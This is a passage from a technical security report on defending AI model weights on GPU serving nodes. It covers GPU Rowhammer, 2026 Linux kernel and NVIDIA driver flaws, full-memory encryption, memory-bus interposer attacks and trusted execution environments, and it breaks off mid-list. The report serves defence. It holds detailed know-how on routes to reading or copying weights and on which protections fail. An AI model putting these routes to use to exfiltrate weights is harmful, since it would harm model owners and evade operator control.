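All the cards on which these attacks worked use GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation GPUs. The largest AI clusters mostly use GPUs with HBM, where published tests have found no bit flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported none on an A100, which uses HBM2e, and *GPUThor* reported none in a 1 GB sample of an A30, which uses HBM2. Both teams had developed their techniques on GDDR6, and *GPUThor* notes that other cards may need different access patterns. These results show that existing attacks don't transfer directly to HBM, but HBM could still be vulnerable. NVIDIA's notice suggests that GPUs from the Hopper and Blackwell generations, whose data-centre models use newer HBM, may be susceptible.

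NVIDIA first responded by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that this advice covered several generations of workstation and data-centre GPUs. ECC was effective against all the attacks in the table, which the researchers ran with ECC off. On GDDR6 cards, it takes up 6.25 per cent of memory and slows some work by up to 10 per cent. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default. Consumer cards without ECC had no defence against GPUBreach, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

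GPUThor then defeated ECC on the RTX A6000. By hitting the rows next to their target harder than earlier attacks had, Lin and colleagues produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation models with ECC off. With it on, they looked for errors that ECC could not repair:

- They found one triple-bit error that ECC failed to detect. Reusing the GPUBreach method with it, they became root even with the IOMMU on.
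- They found 94 double-bit errors, 26 of them usable for an attack. ECC detected these, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program. That was long enough to become root only if the IOMMU was off.

Finding a usable error without triggering the GPU's repair mechanism took about four days on the tested card, and the attack itself then took under two minutes. An operator who monitors error counts would have time to notice the preparation.

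NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, which also reported that the exploit code would become public on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for American research, relayed the guidance to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an enforced IOMMU, using its data-centre products where the stakes are higher, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. NVIDIA assigned no vulnerability number, and a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem.

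NVIDIA also advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is consistent with the double-bit errors, but the triple-bit error and GPUBreach both bypassed an IOMMU. Monitoring has gaps as well. GPUThor found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that undetected errors never trigger the repair mechanism. Operators of nodes with GDDR6 cards should therefore enable both ECC and IOMMU translation, and avoid sharing a GPU that holds the weights with people who should not have them.

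## How often do Linux and GPU driver flaws defeat these protections?

The kernel enforces lockdown, SELinux, ptrace_scope and the limits on BPF, and it programs the IOMMU, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory can switch all of them off. Between late April and late November 2026, researchers published at least nine Linux flaws that could give an attacker root or access to kernel memory. The most publicised gave only root and left lockdown working, but others gave access to kernel memory. Flaws in GPU drivers can also give that access.

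### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and their successors

The security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, on 29 April 2026. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* traces it to a 2017 change that sped up the kernel's encryption interface by processing data in place instead of copying it. The change let an attacker overwrite a few bytes in the kernel's cached copy of any file they could read. Someone with an ordinary account could become root by altering the cached copy of a program that runs as root. Theori's demonstration worked unmodified on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16.

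Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag on 7 May. It combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code that have the same effect. One, from 2017, is in IPsec, which encrypts network packets. The other, from 2023, is in RxRPC, a less common protocol. Ubuntu's AppArmor policy sometimes blocks the IPsec flaw, but Ubuntu loads the RxRPC module by default, so the pair gave root access on every major distribution in Kim's tests.

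*Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) describes two more flaws from the same month. Fragnesia was an old error that became exploitable because the Dirty Frag fix opened a new path to it. PinTheft affects a networking module that, among common distributions, only Arch Linux ships by default.

In October, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported six further flaws, one with a working root exploit and no merged fix. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* also links that flaw to the Dirty Frag fix. The company TuxCare used the exploit to gain root access on current versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. The same month, *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) covered Bad Epoll, a flaw that researchers at Seoul National University had used to gain root access in Google's reward programme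 for kernel exploits.

Three other flaws from that autumn are more serious because they expose kernel memory, two of them over the network:

| Flaw | Made public | Dates from | Who can use it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | 2017 | any local account | root, by altering cached files |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | 2017 and 2023 | any local account | the same |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | exposed by the Dirty Frag fix | a local account | the same |
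| PinTheft | May | not reported | a local account, if the module is available | the same |
| TCP flaw (CVE-2026-98432) | October | Linux 4.4 (2016) | anyone who can reach a listening port | corrupted kernel memory, and root in some setups |
| NFS2ROOT | November | 2014 | anyone who can reach an affected NFS file server | reading and writing kernel memory, then root |
| KVM escape (CVE-2026-99312) | November | a 2022 fix | root inside a virtual machine on some AMD hosts | reading and writing the host's memory |

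### What this does to a verified, read-only image

These flaws let an attacker change the cached copy of a file after dm-verity has checked it. Qualys' *Dirty Frag* warns that tools which hash files on disk miss the change, and that the altered copy stays in use until the node restarts or someone clears the page cache. The node can therefore run a program the attacker has changed even though every block of the image passes verification.

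Execution rules such as IPE don't help much either, because the altered copy still appears to come from the verified partition.

The published Copy Fail exploit altered `su`, a program that any user can start and that runs as root. A minimal image may leave out such programs, which would defeat this exploit, but an attacker could look for another target, such as a library that a root process uses.

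Containers share the page cache too. If the logging sidecar and the server on the example node use the same base image, they often share one cached copy of its libraries. Without becoming root, an attacker in the sidecar could in principle alter code that the eight workers run. Setting ptrace_scope to 3 would not prevent this because no process attaches to another. SELinux's rule against writing to the server's files would not prevent it either, because the kernel makes the change. The flaws work only on files the attacker can read, so operators can reduce the risk by building the sidecar from a separate image and denying other domains read access to the server's program files.

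### Root only, or the kernel as well?

Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia give an attacker root but leave the kernel's own code and data intact, so lockdown should still work. The kernel checks a module's signature on the bytes it is about to load, so a module altered in the page cache fails the check. Without lockdown, the same attacker could load an unsigned module.

PinTheft's published exploit also gains root access but goes no further. However, the flaw leaves the kernel with a pointer to memory it has already freed. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to reach the kernel's own data, so operators should rely less on lockdown against this flaw.

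Lockdown offers no dependable protection against the TCP flaw or NFS2ROOT, which corrupt kernel memory. TechRadar's *Linux users beware* quotes the security firm OpenSec on NFS2ROOT: "Kernel hardening does not remove the overflow." Serving nodes rarely need to run an NFS server, but the storage machines that hold checkpoints may run one.

The TCP flaw is harder to avoid because every node listens on some port. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*, researchers at Anthropic built a private root exploit against programs that accept Multipath TCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several network paths. Go programs have accepted it by default since Go 1.24, if the kernel supports it. Many Kubernetes components and monitoring agents are written in Go, so a node may be open to this attack even if nobody turned the feature on.

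An attacker can exploit the KVM flaw without an account on the host. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, researchers read about 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean, almost as much as the example model's 140 GB.

### Why the GPU driver is a special case

An operator can remove most kernel features that a node doesn't use, but not the GPU driver, which the node needs. NVIDIA's Linux driver has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and full kernel privilege. The security company Quarkslab explains that the driver takes requests through device files, most of which unprivileged users can open. NVIDIA's libraries normally send these requests, but any program with access to the files can send them directly. Neither lockdown nor SELinux does much to filter the requests.

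Quarkslab found two flaws in NVIDIA's open-source GPU driver, which NVIDIA has recommended for consumer and server hardware since 2024. An unprivileged process could combine them to read and write kernel memory, which amounts to a kernel compromise.

The demonstration ran on a laptop and relied partly on hardware that servers usually lack. It also left most new requests to the driver hanging, which engineers would notice on a busy serving node. An attacker would therefore need to adapt it for a data centre, though the driver package Quarkslab tested came from NVIDIA's server branch.

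NVIDIA released fixes in October 2025. Quarkslab found that NVIDIA had added a safer function to prevent the more serious flaw but used it in only one place. So other parts of the driver may still contain the error, though Quarkslab had not tested this.

On the example node, the health monitor can open the GPU device files too. An attacker who took over the monitor could use a flaw like the one Quarkslab described to gain control of the kernel and then copy all 140 GB.

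### NVIDIA's bulletins in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches. One flaw from summer 2025, scored 7.3 out of 10 in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025), let an attacker access memory outside the permitted range. When NVIDIA released more fixes that autumn, heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks.

The 2026 bulletins were much longer by the autumn:

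| Bulletin | Flaws | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, main flaws | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| September 2026, display driver | 98 | 0 | 63 | 35 |
| September 2026, virtual GPU software | 16 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The May figures come from ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを*. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws in all, the worst of which scored 8.8. For September, Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) breaks down the display driver's flaws, and DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* gives the totals used to calculate the virtual GPU row.

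These counts cover Windows as well as Linux, so they overstate the number of flaws that affect an AI node. Many of the flaws can only crash the driver. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the critical one a score of 9.9. That flaw is in the Linux software that divides a GPU between virtual machines, so it matters more to cloud providers than to a company that runs one model on its own hardware.

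The total rose from 14 to 114 in four months. More people searching with better tools would produce the same increase even if the driver had not become less safe.

### The part that AI tools played

Theori, which makes the AI tool Xint Code, says the tool found Copy Fail in about an hour of scanning the kernel's encryption code, from a single prompt. There is also independent evidence that AI tools are finding real kernel flaws. InfoQ reports that the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini found five by running Claude Code on every source file in turn. Kernel maintainers told him that their security lists were receiving five to ten valid reports a day, whereas AI reports had previously been mostly noise.

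Rice says the team behind Fragnesia and PinTheft also uses AI tools. According to the-geek.ru's *В Linux нашли опасную уязвимость, которая оставалась незамеченной 12 лет*, OpenSec credits its Antara system with finding NFS2ROOT and building the exploit. A researcher at France's cybersecurity agency had found the same flaw independently and submitted a fix in August.

AI tools have also made it harder for defenders to judge the danger. People published more than 300 supposed exploits for Copy Fail, but over 85 per cent of those that Rice's company reviewed added nothing of substance. Some AI-written accounts misdescribed how the flaws work. More worryingly, Rice found that working exploits now appear within hours of a fix entering the public source code, rather than weeks, as before.

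### How quickly fixes reach a node

Copy Fail's fix entered the standard kernel on 1 April, four weeks before the disclosure, but major distributions began shipping it only after 29 April. In the meantime, anyone who understood the public change could have attacked nearly every Linux server. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

The Dirty Frag exploit came out before distributions had patches. Kim had reported it privately and planned to publish on 12 May, but someone else published one of the two flaws on 7 May. AlmaLinux released test kernels that day and final ones the next.

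The autumn fixes took longer. Developers committed the TCP fix on 5 October, but later that month The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) still reported no fixes for Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Both distributions have since released fixes. Stable kernels with the KVM fix came out on 17 November. Eight days later, Debian 13 had an update, but Debian 12 and the supported Ubuntu releases from 22.04 on, including Ubuntu's kernels for the large clouds, did not.

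Installing each fix normally requires a restart. Suppose an operator takes four weeks to update and restart its fleet, as Cloudflare does for its edge servers, and starts on the day each flaw becomes public. Some of its nodes would have been vulnerable to at least one flaw for about 12 of the 30 weeks between 29 April and 25 November, counting only flaws with known dates. Serving nodes can restart in small groups, but a training job has to stop and resume from a checkpoint, so training clusters are likely to wait longer to install fixes.

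OSG told its members in May that GPU driver updates may also require restarting GPU workloads or whole systems, and that members should update shared machines first. In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company responsible for GPU servers on a closed network asked NVIDIA whether it had to patch, since an attacker would need local access. A closed network makes the attack less likely, but a dishonest administrator or a compromised container already has local access.

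### Removing code that the node does not need

Much of the Linux kernel is irrelevant to an AI node. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026), an update to the kernel it builds for NVIDIA systems, fixed flaws in 15 subsystems. Several of these are seldom used on a serving node, including two file systems for clustered storage, a protocol for wireless mesh networks, and RxRPC, the source of half of Dirty Frag.

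After Copy Fail, Theori advised blocking the affected module until a patch was available. This has three limits:

- CERT/CC, the American vulnerability-coordination centre, points out that some kernels have the code built in, so there is no module to block.
- Blocking one module does nothing about the next flaw. Nodes that had blocked Copy Fail's module were still open to Dirty Frag.
- Something may need the module. Blocking the IPsec modules removes encryption from any cluster that uses IPsec between its nodes.

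An allow-list works better than a growing list of banned modules. During start-up, the operator loads the modules the node needs and then sets the kernel's modules_disabled switch, which blocks all further loading until a restart. This would stop PinTheft, and the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag, on any node that had not already loaded the vulnerable modules. A company that builds its own kernel can leave out the code for those modules. Neither method helps with flaws in parts of the kernel that every node uses, such as the TCP code.

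### Changing the kernel while it runs

Live patching replaces a faulty kernel function in memory without a restart. It suits small fixes like the one for Copy Fail, which mostly undid one optimisation. Fixes that change how the kernel lays out its data are much harder to apply this way. Someone has to prepare and test the patch for each kernel version, and distributors' live-patching services generally cover their own kernels, not NVIDIA's driver. Under lockdown, the patch needs a trusted signature like any other module. Live patching can shorten the exposure to some flaws, but the operator still has to restart eventually.

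A cruder option is to make a vulnerable function return an error whenever something calls it. An administrator could do this within minutes of a disclosure, before a patch exists, but it won't work if the node needs the function. An attacker with root could also use it on the functions that enforce lockdown or SELinux, so the feature would have to accept only signed instructions or stay off on locked-down nodes.

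Cloudflare's BPF rule against Copy Fail had much the same effect by blocking the requests that could reach the flaw. The rule was practical because few programs use the kernel's encryption interface directly. A similar rule could not protect against the TCP flaw without cutting the node off from the network.

### Separate kernels for less trusted code

Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd, quoted by InfoQ, argues that the real weakness behind Copy Fail is that containers share one kernel. For untrusted code, particularly code that AI agents write and run, he recommends either small virtual machines such as Firecracker's, which each have their own kernel, or gVisor, a program that handles most system calls in place of the host's kernel.

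A virtual machine would work well for the logging sidecar, which doesn't need a GPU. An attacker who used Copy Fail there would alter only the page cache of the sidecar's own kernel. This boundary can fail too, as the November flaw showed, but that flaw affects only AMD hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines. Operators who don't need that feature can turn it off.

Isolation is less effective for the server, because the GPU driver has to run somewhere. gVisor passes a limited set of GPU requests to the driver on the host. This keeps some vulnerable code out of reach, but a flaw in how the driver handles a permitted request still gives an attacker a path to the host's kernel. With a virtual machine, the host can hand the whole GPU to the guest, which then runs the driver itself. An attacker who exploits the driver controls only that guest, so other customers and the host are safer.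 But the guest also holds the weights the operator wanted to protect, so the attacker can still reach them.

Running each of the eight workers in a separate virtual machine would still limit the loss from a driver compromise to 17.5 GB, but the workers would lose their shared memory and possibly the fast links between GPUs.

### Moving driver work onto the GPU

Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor, which runs much of the driver's management code as signed firmware. An error in that firmware no longer corrupts the host's kernel directly, and the kernel runs less code. NVIDIA's open modules depend on this design, but the two flaws Quarkslab found were both in the driver code that remains on the CPU. That code still has to check each program's requests and manage its memory.

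Moving code to the GPU also makes the kernel rely on messages from the GPU, and GPUBreach forged such messages. The move therefore protects the host only if the driver checks them. Firmware errors still endanger the weights in HBM, which the GPU's processor manages, and Security NEXT reports that some of the flaws in the September bulletin are in firmware.

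## What does full-memory encryption stop?

Full-memory encryption stops someone who opens the server from reading data off its memory chips. The chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, so without encryption a thief could in principle remove them and recover decrypted weights from the page cache. Kernel and driver updates don't prevent this. With full-memory encryption, the CPU encrypts data on its way to the chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the chips hold only ciphertext. The encryption doesn't affect running programs, including any that an attacker has started.

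### How long memory lasts without power

Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor that leaks, so the memory controller recharges it every few milliseconds. Without power the charge fades over seconds, and cold slows the loss. In 2008, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, in *Lest We Remember*, tested memory from computers built between 1999 and 2007:

| Condition | What survived without power |
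|---|---|
| Normal operating temperature (25 to 44 °C) | nothing after 2.5 seconds on the fastest-fading machine, or about 35 seconds on the slowest |
| Cooled to about −50 °C | about 99.9 per cent of bits after one minute |
| Stored in liquid nitrogen (one module) | 99.8 per cent of bits after one hour |

Newer machines in the study generally lost data faster than older ones. All of them predate today's memory, so these times are only a rough guide to how long today's memory keeps data.

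A thief would gain more from a key than from a damaged copy of the weights. Encryption software usually stores values calculated from the key alongside it. Halderman and colleagues used these values to correct errors, and could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds, even with 10 per cent of its bits wrong. Weights have no such redundancy. If 0.1 per cent of bits are wrong, about 1.6 per cent of 16-bit weights contain an error, and the harm to the model depends on which bits changed.

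Restarting a node doesn't necessarily erase its memory. On the servers and high-end desktops researchers examined that supported error-correcting memory, the firmware cleared everything at start-up and offered no way to skip this step. But a thief could move the modules to a machine that doesn't clear them.

Persistent memory modules (NVDIMMs) are designed to keep their data without power. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) compares one to a hard drive that someone can pull out with its data intact.

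### How the CPU encrypts memory

Intel (2022) presents Total Memory Encryption (TME) as an answer to cold-boot attacks, which recover data from memory after a loss of power or a restart, and to other physical attacks on memory. It works in three stages:

1. Early in start-up, the firmware turns TME on and locks the settings until the next CPU reset.
2. A security engine in the processor derives a key from a secret fused into the chip at manufacture and a value that changes at each boot. Software can't read the key.
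3. An encryption engine on the path to external memory encrypts everything that leaves the chip and decrypts everything that returns. Data in the CPU's caches stays in plaintext.

The engine uses AES-XTS, a standard mode designed for disks, and handles 16 bytes at a time. In simplified form, it computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, E is AES encryption with the memory key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. T is known as the tweak. According to a technical paper from Intel (2026), the engine produces it by encrypting the physical address with a second key. The same 16 bytes therefore look different at two addresses, so an attacker can't usefully move ciphertext from one place to another. But the same 16 bytes at the same address always give the same ciphertext until the key changes.

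AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME) follows a similar design. Each memory controller has its own AES engine, and a separate security processor on the chip creates a random 128-bit key at every reset. The two companies offer four main modes:

| Mode | Keys | What it encrypts | How the operator turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TME | one | all memory, except ranges the firmware excludes | firmware setting |
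| Intel TME-MK (multi-key) | several, for example one per virtual machine | each page with the key that its page-table entry selects | firmware setting, then the operating system or hypervisor assigns keys |
| AMD SME | one | pages that the operating system marks | firmware setting, plus the kernel parameter `mem_encrypt=on` |
| AMD transparent SME | one | all memory, whatever the operating system marks | firmware setting |

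If any of these covers all of memory, a stolen module holds only ciphertext, and the key stays in the CPU. Restarting the server into another system doesn't help the thief, because the new key can't decrypt the old contents. The one exception Intel allows is that persistent memory can reuse its key across restarts, since its owner normally wants the data back.

### Checking that it is on

A server that supports memory encryption may not be using it. Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* distinguishes three states of Secure Memory Encryption (SME). SME is "supported" if the CPU has it, "enabled" if the firmware has set a particular bit, and "active" only if the kernel is marking pages for encryption. If the firmware leaves the bit off, `mem_encrypt=on` has no effect. The firmware may leave it off because SME uses some physical address bits, which can conflict with what the machine's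 devices need. Transparent SME encrypts memory even if the kernel isn't marking pages, so an operator who checks only the kernel's status could wrongly conclude that memory is unencrypted.

On Intel servers, Total Memory Encryption (TME) can be enabled while ordinary memory stays in plaintext. An Intel specification (2026) includes a bypass bit that turns off encryption for the default key, which covers all memory that software hasn't assigned another key. Programs that check for TME therefore have to read both the enable bit and the bypass bit. The CPU's encryption engine may also not protect memory attached through an external controller, such as a CXL expansion card. The firmware reports to the operating system which ranges the CPU can encrypt.

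### Why a read by root arrives decrypted

The encryption engine decrypts data regardless of which program asked for it. When root reads a worker's memory through ptrace, or the whole direct map through /proc/kcore, the CPU fetches the ciphertext and returns plaintext. Oracle says the data reaches the processor in its original form "without any software intervention". Intel compares TME to storage encryption, which also doesn't stop programs on a running server from opening its files.

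Devices can also get plaintext from encrypted memory. Kaplan and colleagues explain that a device can use DMA on SME-encrypted memory if the address it sends has the encryption bit set. The IOMMU can set that bit for older devices. A GPU needs this access to load weights, but a compromised network card can use the same mechanism to read plaintext.

Modes that can encrypt pages selectively may also protect guests from some tools on the host. AMD (2018) gives an example in which a host administrator steals credit-card numbers from a virtual machine's memory with a single command. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a hypervisor could use SME to encrypt only its guests' memory, so that an administrator with memory-scanning tools couldn't read it. This may stop tools that use the host's unencrypted mappings. But the hypervisor decides which mappings carry the encryption bit, and all memory shares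 one key, so an attacker with code in the host's kernel could create an encrypted mapping and read the guest's memory.

TME-MK has the same limitation on an ordinary host, because Intel lets the hypervisor use any key with any page. Only confidential computing takes that control away from the host.

### What it costs

Encryption adds a small delay each time the CPU accesses main memory instead of its caches. Intel expects the overall effect to be "relatively small" and highly dependent on the workload, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate a very small effect. Both are vendors' expectations rather than benchmark results. Intel also notes that bypassing the engine can improve performance on some processors, so the delay is evidently measurable there.

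Full-memory encryption should slow a serving node very little. The GPUs read the weights from HBM, and main memory is busiest during loading, when disk speed is the limit. Encryption engines built for server memory handle far more data per second than the disks can deliver. The delay could matter more on training nodes that prepare data on the CPU. An operator can measure it by timing the same job with encryption on and off.

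### Why the ciphertext repeats

A stronger design would mix a fresh value into every write, so that the same data never gave the same ciphertext twice. The CPU would have to store that value and read it back to decrypt. If the value were an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte cache line, the counters for 1 TB of memory would take up 125 GB.

Counters alone would not stop replay, in which an attacker replaces a memory line with an older copy, because the attacker could restore the old counter too. To detect this, the CPU has to check the counters against a value it keeps on the chip, usually through a tree of hashes like dm-verity's. Unlike dm-verity's tree, this one would change with every write, and many memory accesses would trigger several more to check or update the tree.

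Earlier versions of SGX, Intel's technology for isolating part of a program from the rest of the machine, accepted this overhead for a small area of memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel gave up those protections when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB for servers. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives the same reason for server chips generally, where encryption must keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second.

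Intel has an optional mode that detects some tampering with encrypted memory. It adds a 29-bit authentication code to each cache line, calculated from the ciphertext, its address and a secret key. If someone changes the line or moves it, the check fails. The code is stored in space that memory modules reserve for error correction, so the mode uses no extra bandwidth, but the memory can correct fewer hardware faults. The calculation doesn't include a counter, so an old line put back at its original address should still pass. The specification doesn't allow this mode for plain TME, so it protects only memory that uses the additional keys.

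### What an interposer on the memory bus can see

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It can record traffic or, in some designs, alter it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the addresses on the bus are unencrypted, so an observer can see which parts of memory a program uses. Researchers at the time estimated that the equipment cost about $170,000, which made the threat seem remote. Three attacks published in September and October 2025 cost far less and targeted the data itself.

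All three targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), the hardware-isolated areas used for confidential computing. SGX is one kind of TEE, and Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are others that protect whole virtual machines. They depend on the same encryption engines as ordinary memory encryption.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of the hardware | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | up to about $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
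| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under $50 | plaintext of SGX memory, and false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

DDR5 is the newer of the two memory generations. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the hardware and the software it started, so a stolen attestation key lets an ordinary machine pass for a protected one.

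**WireTap** only observes memory traffic. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted SGX keys directly from that traffic. They relied on the repetition described above. If a program handles only a few possible values at an address, the attacker can learn which ciphertext belongs to which value and then recognise each ciphertext when it reappears.

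**Battering RAM** interferes with the traffic. The interposer behaves normally during start-up and then, when switched, redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt or replay the encrypted data. KU Leuven, where much of the research team works, says the attack builds on the team's 2024 BadRAM attack, which Intel and AMD answered with software fixes. Firmware now looks for duplicate addresses before it enables confidential computing, but Battering RAM creates them after that check.

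TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, which current Intel and AMD server chips use. The attack worked on an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. AMD's latest processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but this feature doesn't cover the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys on these processors from constant-time OpenSSL code, which is designed to resist timing attacks.

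The attack on Intel also needed control of the operating system's kernel, which the team modified to place the data on the one memory channel it could observe. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes. A cleaner with a few minutes in the server room could not do it alone, but a provider's administrator might have both physical and kernel access.

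### Why the vendors will not fix it

Intel and AMD consider all three attacks out of scope. In its response to the DDR4 attacks, Intel said, as it had in a 2021 publication, that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. It did not plan to assign vulnerability numbers, but it recommends the integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected and leaves the policy unchanged. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

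Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors documented the limit in advance, but many customers bought confidential computing because it seemed to remove the need to trust whoever runs the servers. An AI company can control who enters its own data centre, but if it rents machines, it depends on the provider to do this.

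In a 2026 follow-up poster, Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update, the usual way to change a processor already in service, cannot change the encryption engine. They expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. They suggest remedies based on the hardware's location, such as having a key service release secrets only to individual processors that the operator knows are in a secure building.

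### Could repeated ciphertext give away the weights?

The published attacks recovered keys and other secrets held in TEEs, but none was designed to copy a model. The following analysis of the example node is based on reasoning, not experimental results.

Each 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights. If each weight has about 10 bits an attacker can't predict, the block has 2^80 likely values. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take about 38 million years, and the attacker would have to start again for each of the 8.75 billion blocks in the 140 GB because the tweak differs at each address. Compressing the model doesn't make this much easier. At 4 bits per weight, a block holds 32 weights, and even 3 unpredictable bits in each would give 2^96 values.

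Some blocks would be easier to recognise, such as blocks of zeros from padding or a heavily pruned model, because zeros are an obvious guess. An attacker could also check whether a node runs a particular public model, which would reveal the choice of model but no new weights.

A lightly fine-tuned version of a public model is the most exposed. If fine-tuning moved each weight by at most one rounding step up or down, each weight has three candidates and each block of eight weights has 3^8, or 6,561. At the same speed, checking all 8.75 billion blocks would take about 16 hours. This assumes the attacker can see all the memory traffic. TEE.fail's equipment observed one of 16 memory channels, which would carry about 8.75 GB of the weights if the server spreads them evenly.

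The larger obstacle is encrypting the guesses, because each one has to pass through the CPU's encryption engine at the right address and under the right key. On an ordinary node with TME or SME, software with enough control to do this could read the weights directly. A confidential virtual machine has its own key, so the attacker would have to get the guest to encrypt the guesses.

Recovering a key is more realistic than recovering weights, though probably not the 32-byte key that decrypts the weight files. Its two halves are random 16-byte blocks, which are even harder to guess than weights. TEE.fail recovered signing keys, which are exposed because the signing code processes the secret a few bits at a time and loads one of a small set of stored values for each piece. Repeated ciphertext reveals which value the code loaded, and combining the pieces gives the key.

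A node may use a key of that type to identify itself to the service that hands out the decryption key. Anyone who steals the node's key could pose as the node, request the decryption key and decrypt a copy of the stored files. Chuang and colleagues used a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its master key in SGX. They took one node's private key from memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

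A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a short-term remedy for repeated ciphertext, which is to put a changing 64-bit counter in every 16-byte block. This leaves half of each block for data. That could be acceptable for a small program that handles only keys, but 140 GB of weights would grow to 280 GB.

Battering RAM is more dangerous for weights because it doesn't depend on guessing. Keysight says the attack allows arbitrary plaintext reads and writes of SGX memory, so it could in principle copy weights from an enclave on a DDR4 server, at least from the memory module it is attached to.

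### The copy on the GPU

TME and SME protect only the memory behind the CPU's own memory controllers. On the example node, they cover the page cache, decrypted files and pinned buffers in main memory, but not the 17.5 GB of weights in each GPU's HBM, which only the GPU could encrypt. They also don't cover transfers between main memory and the GPU. When a GPU loads weights by DMA, the CPU decrypts them before they cross the PCIe bus, where the Hermes attack recorded its traffic.

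## Can hardware keep weights from a compromised host?

With ordinary memory encryption, an attacker who controls a node's kernel or hypervisor can still read every copy of the weights in main memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by running the serving program in a confidential virtual machine, where the CPU, rather than the host's software, controls who can read the memory. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can extend this protection to the weights in HBM. An attacker with root on the host then cannot read the weights, although one with root inside the virtual machine still can.

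### What the host can no longer do

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a TEE's hardware encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the host never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and supports attestation. The paper counts replay among the kinds of tampering detected, but Intel does not claim that its hardware detects replay by attackers on the memory bus.

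With Intel's TDX, the CPU gives each confidential guest its own key and checks each access to the guest's private pages. This stops the hypervisor from assigning the guest's key to its own mappings, which ordinary multi-key encryption allows. Root on the host can't get the guest's plaintext by using ptrace on the process that runs the guest or by reading /proc/kcore, and neither can an attacker who escapes from another virtual machine into the host's kernel. Network cards and other devices under the host's control can access only the pages that the guest has deliberately shared.

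The host still schedules the guest and supplies its disk and network, so an attacker on the host can stop the service or delete the encrypted files.

### Releasing the key after attestation

A TEE is useful only if the weights' decryption key goes to a genuine one. The operator therefore keeps the key in a separate service, which releases it in steps like these:

1. As the guest starts, the CPU records hashes of the software it loads.
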